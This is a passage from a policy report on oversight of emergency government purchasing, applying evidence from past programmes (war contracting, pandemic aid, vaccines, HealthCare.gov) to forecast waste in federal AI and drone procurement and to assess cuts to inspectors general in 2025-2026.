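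However, the formula counts only money. If an untested drone kills the wrong people, the harm doesn't appear in a loss rate, so an agency buying weapons should accept a longer delay than the table suggests. The formula also doesn't apply to controls that don't reduce losses, such as a form that nobody reads, which isn't worth even a day's delay.

### Does oversight slow projects down?

The best-known evidence against oversight comes from *Oversight and Efficiency in Public Projects* (Calvo, Cui and Serpa, 2019), which examined 262,857 projects run by 71 US federal agencies. Officials actively oversee a contractor's operations if the project's budget is above a cut-off, and skip most of those checks if it is below. Projects just above and just below the cut-off should otherwise be similar, so the economists attributed the differences between them to oversight.

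In the study, oversight increased delays by 6.1 to 13.8 percent and cost overruns by 1.4 to 1.6 percent. Even if the first figure refers to a project's whole planned length, a year-long project would finish only three to seven weeks later, well under the 2.8 months in the 18-month purchase example. The study measured time and cost, so it can't show whether oversight prevented fraud or produced better work.

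Carril (2021), in *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, used a change in the value of a similar federal contracting threshold to study the effects of the extra rules. Contracts under more scrutiny performed worse. The rules also discouraged some purchases, which may or may not have been a loss. Many contracts clustered at the threshold, which suggests that officials shaped their purchases to avoid the extra rules.

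That clustering also complicates the comparison made by Calvo and his colleagues, whose cut-off was $150,000, according to Haynes in *Optimizing Oversight for Improved Project Delivery*. If officials can choose which side of the cut-off a project falls on, the projects on either side may differ in ways unrelated to oversight. For example, an experienced official with a trusted supplier might trim the budget to stay below it. Both studies still find that detailed procedures impose real costs on small contracts, but neither can show what would happen without them on a contract worth billions.

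Oversight was most disruptive when the contractor was new to government work and least disruptive, or even helpful, when the contractor was experienced and charged for time and materials. Serpa told Haynes that long-standing contractors learn to get around the system, and that oversight also helps when few companies bid. By this pattern, a small AI company with a fixed price and many competitors needs less supervision than a large supplier that wins without competition and charges by use. The health department's stopgap contract with Anthropic is closer to the second case.

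Studies of officials' freedom to choose suppliers also give mixed results. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo) examines Italian public works, where officials have more say over whom to invite to bid on smaller contracts. The extra freedom didn't worsen the measured results and may have improved them, but repeat wins by the same firms were more common. VoxEU's *Public procurement* reports other Italian evidence that discretion led to worse choices of supplier, mainly in municipalities with less educated officials, less openness and a higher risk of corruption. This complicates the speed argument in the United States, where agencies want more freedom to buy AI but tell GAO that they lack people who understand it.

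### Monitoring without more paperwork

Other researchers have found that monitoring can speed up work or cut costs without delaying it. In 2011 the Italian region of Tuscany began monitoring local building projects worth at least €500,000 if the region paid at least half the cost. Towns had to check each project's schedule and share the results with regional officials, who could press the towns to act if work slowed. The law added no other administrative requirements.

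Gori, Lattarulo and Mariani (2021), in *The expediting effect of monitoring on infrastructural works*, compared projects near those two cut-offs. They estimated that monitoring raised the chance of finishing within six months by 63 percentage points, and the chance that a project still unfinished would be completed in the next six months by 24 points. The effect after a year was smaller and could have been zero. The estimates rest on only 143 projects, and the true effect in the first six months could plausibly be from 37 to 90 points. The researchers also work for the region's own planning institute. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that all oversight slows projects down.

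An experiment in Peru tested an even lighter control. Lagunes (2017) randomly chose half of 200 district governments to receive letters saying that a civil society group, backed by the country's anti-corruption agency, was monitoring particular building projects. Costs fell substantially in those districts. Completion rates were almost the same, at 85 percent with the letters and 87 percent without, according to EGAP's *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru*. Lagunes also checked 52 other projects in the monitored districts and found no sign that officials had shifted waste to them.

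The controls in Tuscany and Peru made officials expect someone to look at their results, whereas the American rules add steps for the buyer and contractor to complete. That may explain why the findings differ, although the studies also cover different countries and kinds of work. None covers software, but they suggest that the number of rules is a poor measure of how well an agency protects its money, and that the Recovery Board's practice of publishing reports and naming offenders was a good kind of control for a government in a hurry.

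### Checks that fit a 30-day deadline

An agency can make several checks without delaying a purchase, and short contract terms are the simplest. Chaudhry's six-month orders give officials a regular chance to stop paying and limit how much an agency overpays as prices fall. Running a full competition every six months would exhaust the staff, so short orders work best under an existing contract with several approved companies. Unlike FEMA with its disaster-planning tool, officials would have to check first that the contract lets them require tests.

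A right to swap models deals with obsolescence directly. Hegseth's strategy requires programme managers to buy AI systems in replaceable parts, with published interfaces that another company can use without the main contractor's help. This is also a control, because a supplier that the agency can replace has less power to raise its price. Writing these terms into the contract takes effort, but they save time at every later change.

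But a new model can be worse at a particular job, so the agency has to test each one. Trump's memorandum tells national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can substantially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. With several suppliers and Hegseth's 30-day target, officials could face a new approval every few weeks. If they can't test that quickly, they will either miss the target or approve models they haven't examined.

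Agencies can test new models quickly if they prepare the tests in advance. An agency can collect a few hundred real tasks with known answers, keep them secret from suppliers and run every new model through them. Collecting the tasks might take weeks the first time, but staff can do it while still using the old model. After that, each test could take days. The Pentagon would need people to do this work, and most of its responsible-AI posts were vacant in February.

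If an agency keeps its old model in service, delaying a purchase to check it also sacrifices less usefulness than the break-even table suggests. The table assumes that staff have no model until the purchase arrives. During an upgrade they still have last month's model, so they lose only the difference in usefulness between the two. If the new model is a fifth more useful, they lose about a sixth of what they would lose in a month with no model at all. Hegseth's rule makes most sense where a new model can do something important that the old one can't, such as finding a weakness in a military network that an enemy might find first. For drafting letters, an agency could skip several releases and lose very little.

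Hardware warrants longer testing than software because a drone's body, batteries and spare parts can stay useful through several generations of its software. If the drone lasts five years, the formula allows months of staged testing before a large order, and buyers can overlap some stages, as Operation Warp Speed did. Obsolescence is a good reason to let the Pentagon replace the drone's software every month, but it doesn't justify buying 150,000 airframes without first testing whether they fly straight.

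## What the cases share and what they predict for AI

Short contracts and tests prepared in advance can solve most of the obsolescence problem, so earlier emergencies are still a useful guide to AI purchases. However, their loss rates range from almost nothing to two-thirds, so nobody can predict the losses on AI from any single emergency.

### Ten cases in one table

The table gives a loss rate only where someone estimated one for the whole programme.

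| Case | Money | Loss rate | What the estimators counted | When controls arrived | Could buyers test first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan | $206 billion | 15 to 29 percent | Waste and fraud, by judgement | Commission created six years in | Often, but few did |
| Rebuilding Afghanistan | $148.2 billion | 18 to 20 percent | Known waste, fraud and abuse, including whole failed programmes | Special inspector six years in | Equipment yes, aid projects rarely |
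| Recovery Act contracts, grants and loans | $276 billion | 0.004 percent | Fraud proved in court | In the same law | Mostly familiar spending |
| US unemployment benefits | About $900 billion | 11 to 15 percent | All fraud, estimated from a sample | Mostly after payment | Identity checks were possible |
| US small-business loans | $1.2 trillion | 3 or 17 percent | Likely fraud, or payments with warning signs | Mostly after payment | Identity checks were possible |
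| British protective equipment | £14.9 billion | About 67 percent | Waste | Inspections ended in June 2023 | Seldom before shipping |
| Warp Speed vaccines | Over $8 billion to six companies | No estimate | | During development | Yes, in trials |
| Armoured trucks | $45 billion to $50 billion | No estimate | | Alongside early orders | Yes, and buyers did |
| HealthCare.gov | $294 million for two systems | No estimate | | Final check weeks before launch | Yes, but officials cut testing |
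| SBInet | About $1 billion | No estimate | | During the project | Yes, but staff rewrote the tests |

Averaging the six rates would produce a meaningless number. The two estimates for small-business loans cover the same money, yet one is more than five times the other. If the choice of method can change a rate that much, a programme with an 11 percent rate was not necessarily better managed than one with 15 percent.

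Weighting the rates by size wouldn't help because unemployment benefits and small-business loans account for about three-quarters of the money in the six rows. The average would mostly reflect how often people lied on application forms. The estimates also err in different directions. The Commission on Wartime Contracting called its own range conservative, while SIGAR's total could be too low or too high.

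The cases with loss rates also overrepresent failures, because auditors look where they expect trouble. Congress creates special inspectors for programmes it is worried about, and hotlines receive complaints about fraud, not reports of purchases that went well. Haste, flexible contracts and weak competition are common among the failures, but the failures alone can't show whether all three are to blame. The vaccine purchases succeeded even though the buyers were in a great hurry and relied on contracts exempt from the normal rules. HealthCare.gov failed at launch even though four companies competed to build each of its systems.

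The last column separates the good purchases from the bad ones more clearly. In the vaccine and truck programmes, someone other than the supplier or the buying office tested the product, and officials acted on the results while they could still change their orders. The officials who bought gowns, the G222 transport planes and HealthCare.gov could have tested more before committing. Clear requirements also matter, because testers need to know what the product is supposed to do.

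Pressure from senior leaders is another possible explanation, since the defence secretary personally pushed the truck programme and the White House watched the Recovery Act closely. But HealthCare.gov was one of President Obama's main priorities before it failed, and British ministers cared intensely about masks. High-level attention can speed up decisions without improving them. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, especially since the list favours programmes with good audits.

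### Corruption or incompetence?

An auditor can often show that an agency paid too much without showing why. The official might have taken a bribe, or might not have known the normal price. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Prat, Bandiera and Valletti, 2008) presents a way to distinguish these causes in Italy. It calls overspending active waste if the official gained from it and passive waste if the official did not, as when red tape makes buying expensive.

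In 2000 Italy created Consip, a central agency that negotiated prices for ordinary goods. Other public bodies could buy at those prices or, in practice, find their own supplier. An official who takes kickbacks would lose them by buying through Consip, so corrupt offices should avoid it. An official who overpays through inexperience loses nothing by using Consip and saves a lot of work. If the public bodies that paid the highest prices were the most likely to use Consip, then most of their overpayment was probably passive waste rather than corruption.

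The data came from a survey by Italy's statistics agency. The survey covered 6,068 purchases of 21 kinds of goods, such as laptops, desks and paper, by 208 public bodies. It recorded details such as brand, model and delivery terms, so the economists could compare prices for nearly identical products. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* (Lotti, Muço and colleagues, 2023) describes the survey in detail.

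Italy's central government bodies paid at least 22 percent more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, and the bodies that paid most were more likely to buy from Consip. Prat and colleagues attributed 83 percent of the waste to passive causes. If every public body had paid as little as those at the 10th percentile, Italy would have spent 21 percent less on these goods, according to a research summary from FREE Policy Briefs.

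One weakness of the test is that central government bodies had to use Consip from 2000 to 2002, while other public bodies were free to choose, so the central bodies' heavy use of it may partly reflect the rule. They could get around the rule by declaring that Consip's products didn't meet their needs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Waste also counts as active under this test only if the official gains from it. If a supplier charges an ignorant official triple the normal price, the waste is passive because the official receives nothing. Sellers can therefore be very opportunistic even when the share of active waste is small.

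Known fraud was a small part of the losses on British protective equipment and in Afghanistan, which fits the Italian pattern. Fraud was the main concern in the American benefit and loan schemes, but those schemes didn't buy products. AI purchases are therefore more likely to suffer from high prices, unused tools and poor requirements than from bribery.

Lotti and her colleagues used the same survey to study purchases outside Consip. After Consip entered a market, public bodies that bought on their own paid 22 percent less on average. Most of the saving came from complex goods such as laptops and projectors, and most of it went to less competent buyers. Prices didn't seem to rise when a Consip deal expired, so buyers probably benefited from knowing what Consip had paid, and not only from being able to threaten suppliers with switching to Consip.

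The General Services Administration's AI deals could help agencies in the same way, but only if they show what AI normally costs. The $1 offers didn't, and officials can't tell from a percentage discount on usage how much a finished task should cost. The GSA could give buyers a better benchmark by publishing what different agencies paid to process, for example, a thousand benefit claims.

### Where old failures could recur

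SIGAR's audits and evaluations recorded 1,911 weaknesses in agencies' controls, and the main types included poor planning, poor monitoring and unreliable data. Six failures recur across the earlier cases, and each is more likely in some AI programmes than in others. Similar conditions in an AI programme don't prove waste, but they suggest where auditors should look first.

Vague requirements make the Pentagon's $54.6 billion drone request the riskiest of these purchases. Officials haven't said publicly how many machines they want or what the machines must do. The Pentagon's separate plan for small attack drones gives quantities and prices, and the supercomputer buyers are at least ordering a particular machine. Civilian agencies fall in between, since GAO found suppliers offering AI to agencies that had no specific requirement for it. As at HealthCare.gov, auditors would probably notice contract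 changes and rising costs before they saw a bad product.

Civilian agencies and the Pentagon both lack people who can check AI suppliers' claims. The national laboratories are much better placed because they can measure a machine's performance themselves. An auditor would probably find missing evidence before finding a false claim. The agency might have only the supplier's test results, just as the officials who bought the G222 had only the manufacturer's word about spare parts.

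The most obvious conflict of interest involving connected firms is at the Pentagon, where Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey are helping to lead a study of future warfare. The Energy Department's case is harder to judge because it hasn't explained how it chose its partners for Equinox and Solstice. The GSA's chatbot deals look healthier because the main rivals all received similar offers. Auditors would start with the written reasons for awards made without competition and with conflict-of-interest forms, although the forms can miss important connections, as Ayanda's did.

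**Abandoned purchases.** Dropping a usage-priced chatbot costs an agency far less than dropping a drone fleet or a supercomputer. For all three, records of use would give the earliest warning of failure. Months before the Air Force let the G222 contract end, the planes' flight hours showed that the programme was failing. Auditors could check flight hours, active users or computing time a year after delivery, instead of waiting for an official to admit that the purchase had failed.

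Unfunded upkeep is a particular risk for reusable drones if Congress pays for them with one-off money. The small attack drones are single-use, so they need little beyond storage, though their batteries and software will age. Chatbots have almost no upkeep apart from usage charges, and paying customers share the running costs of the Lux supercomputer. An auditor could find this problem before anything breaks by looking for drone orders with no budget for spare parts, operators or software after the first year.

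**Late oversight.** GAO has already published a review of civilian AI, which is early by past standards. Military AI is harder for outsiders to follow because the Pentagon, unlike most agencies, doesn't have to publish a list of its AI uses. GAO needed officials' help to choose its military cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities. The clearest warning would be a large drone programme that was already signing contracts when no independent office had planned to test or audit it.

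The prediction about upkeep is one of the firmest because the same failure occurred in Iraq, in Afghanistan and with the armoured trucks, and because it follows from how Congress budgets. Late oversight of drones is also likely, because the Pentagon's new warfare command could start buying before Congress acts. The prediction about connected firms is weaker because it rests mainly on one case, Britain's priority lane.

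### What the old rates would mean in dollars

The table applies three rates from earlier surges to the $7.2 billion of AI obligations in the latest Brookings count, to the Pentagon's drone request, and to the roughly $4 billion that the Senate draft could provide for the same work.

| Loss rate | AI contracts ($7.2 billion) | Drone request ($54.6 billion) | Senate draft (about $4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
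| 1 percent | $0.07 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.04 billion |
| 15 percent | $1.1 billion | $8.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 29 percent | $2.1 billion | $15.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

These sums are analogies, not forecasts. The 1 percent is Devaney's upper limit for fraud under the Recovery Act, while the Commission on Wartime Contracting's 15 and 29 percent also include waste. Much of the jump from 1 to 15 percent therefore comes from counting more kinds of loss. The 15 percent figure isn't the most likely one, and losses could exceed 29 percent. At the rate Britain wasted money on protective equipment, the government would lose $4.8 billion of the $7.2 billion.

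For drones, the size of the budget affects losses more than the choice of loss rate does. The government would lose far less under the Senate draft at 29 percent than under the Pentagon's request at 15 percent. The rate would probably be higher under the request, because the office would have to grow much faster. The table counts only losses, so it doesn't show that a smaller budget also buys fewer working drones.

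Auditors could forecast waste in AI contracts from a random sample, much as the pandemic committee estimated identity fraud. If they drew 200 of the 1,743 contracts in the Brookings collection and found that 30 had given agencies little or no benefit, the proportion among all the contracts would probably be between 10 and 20 percent. Because a few large contracts can account for most of the money, auditors would also need to examine all the largest ones.

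Auditors would have to define "little or no benefit" before they started, so that they couldn't draw the line wherever it produced the most striking result. They would also need a quick method. GAO spent 18 months on the review that covered 13 AI purchases, so it couldn't examine 200 in the same depth. For each purchase, auditors could check whether the product had passed an independent test, whether staff were using it and whether other buyers had paid less.

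### The auditors in 2025 and 2026

Inspectors general would have to do much of this work, and they have lost leaders and staff since January 2025. President Trump fired 17 of them within days of returning to office, according to CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). A May 2025 report by Senate Democrats put the number fired at 19, as Lawfare noted. CREW advocates for ethics in government and has sued the White House budget office, so it isn't neutral, but its letter cites public records for most of its figures.

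A federal court later ruled the mass firing unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *U.S. Government Inspectors General Systematically Losing Independence Under Trump*. In July 2026, 29 of the 72 inspector general posts were vacant, the same number as at the end of 2025. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reported in August that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were among the agencies without a Senate-confirmed inspector general. An acting official can run the office, but one who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid offending the administration.

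Estimates of the staff losses range from 12 to 19 percent. The 12 percent estimate comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which counted employees across all the offices in March 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). *Oversight diminished* (Partnership for Public Service, 2026) reports the 19 percent estimate, which is the average reduction at Cabinet departments between December 2024 and May 2026. That average gives small and large offices equal weight and includes departures after March 2026.

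The Partnership, a non-profit group that works to improve government, also found that Cabinet inspectors general published 15 percent fewer audits and 25 percent fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024. Part of the fall may be temporary, because a government shutdown took up 43 days of those six months, and the number of reports doesn't measure their quality. But the three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, each published less than half their usual number of investigative reports, which suggests that the staff losses contributed to the fall.

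In October 2025 the budget office refused to release money to the council that coordinates inspectors general, although the council had over $27 million in its account. The council shut for 48 days, and its public library of audit reports went offline along with more than two dozen websites and hotlines it ran for inspectors general. According to CREW, the budget office accused inspectors general of being corrupt and partisan without offering evidence.

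A House bill, H.R. 9725, would abolish the council and give some of its work to the budget office. An office that reports to the president would then set policy for the people who audit the president's agencies. The bill's supporters can cite GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), which found that the council's committee for investigating inspectors general was often slow and didn't always keep the required records. Those findings are reasons to reform the committee, but they don't justify giving the budget office that power.

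Inspectors general still identified nearly $66 billion of potential savings in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Strengthening Accountability* (2026). Much of that probably came from audits that began before the cuts, so it is weak evidence of what the smaller offices will find in 2027. Congress has also resisted requests to reduce funding for these offices, which hasn't fallen on average since fiscal year 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs*.

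The Pentagon's inspector general matters most for AI because the largest potential contracts are military. CREW quotes an April 2026 letter from that office declining to investigate a matter because the defence secretary "indicated that he had decided not to pursue" it. The matter may have had nothing to do with contracts, but an inspector general who accepts the secretary's decision as a reason not to investigate would be a weak check on a drone programme that the secretary is personally promoting. The Pentagon also hasn't assessed how its civilian job cuts affect contracting.

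SIGAR had a stronger position because it didn't belong to any department and no agency head could cancel its audits or investigations. Its work led to 171 criminal convictions. It closed on January 31, 2026, as Congress had required. The closure doesn't directly affect AI spending, since SIGAR could examine only Afghanistan, but it removed an example of how Congress can oversee a military programme from outside the Pentagon.

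Congress could create an office like SIGAR for AI and autonomous weapons, but if its first audits took as long as SIGAR's, the Pentagon could have ordered hundreds of thousands of drones before they were published. Extending the pandemic committee's work would be faster because the committee already has staff and data, though its independence is in doubt.

GAO is better protected because it works for Congress, and it published reviews of both civilian and military AI in 2026. But it can't order an agency to stop buying something, and it depends on agencies to carry out its recommendations.
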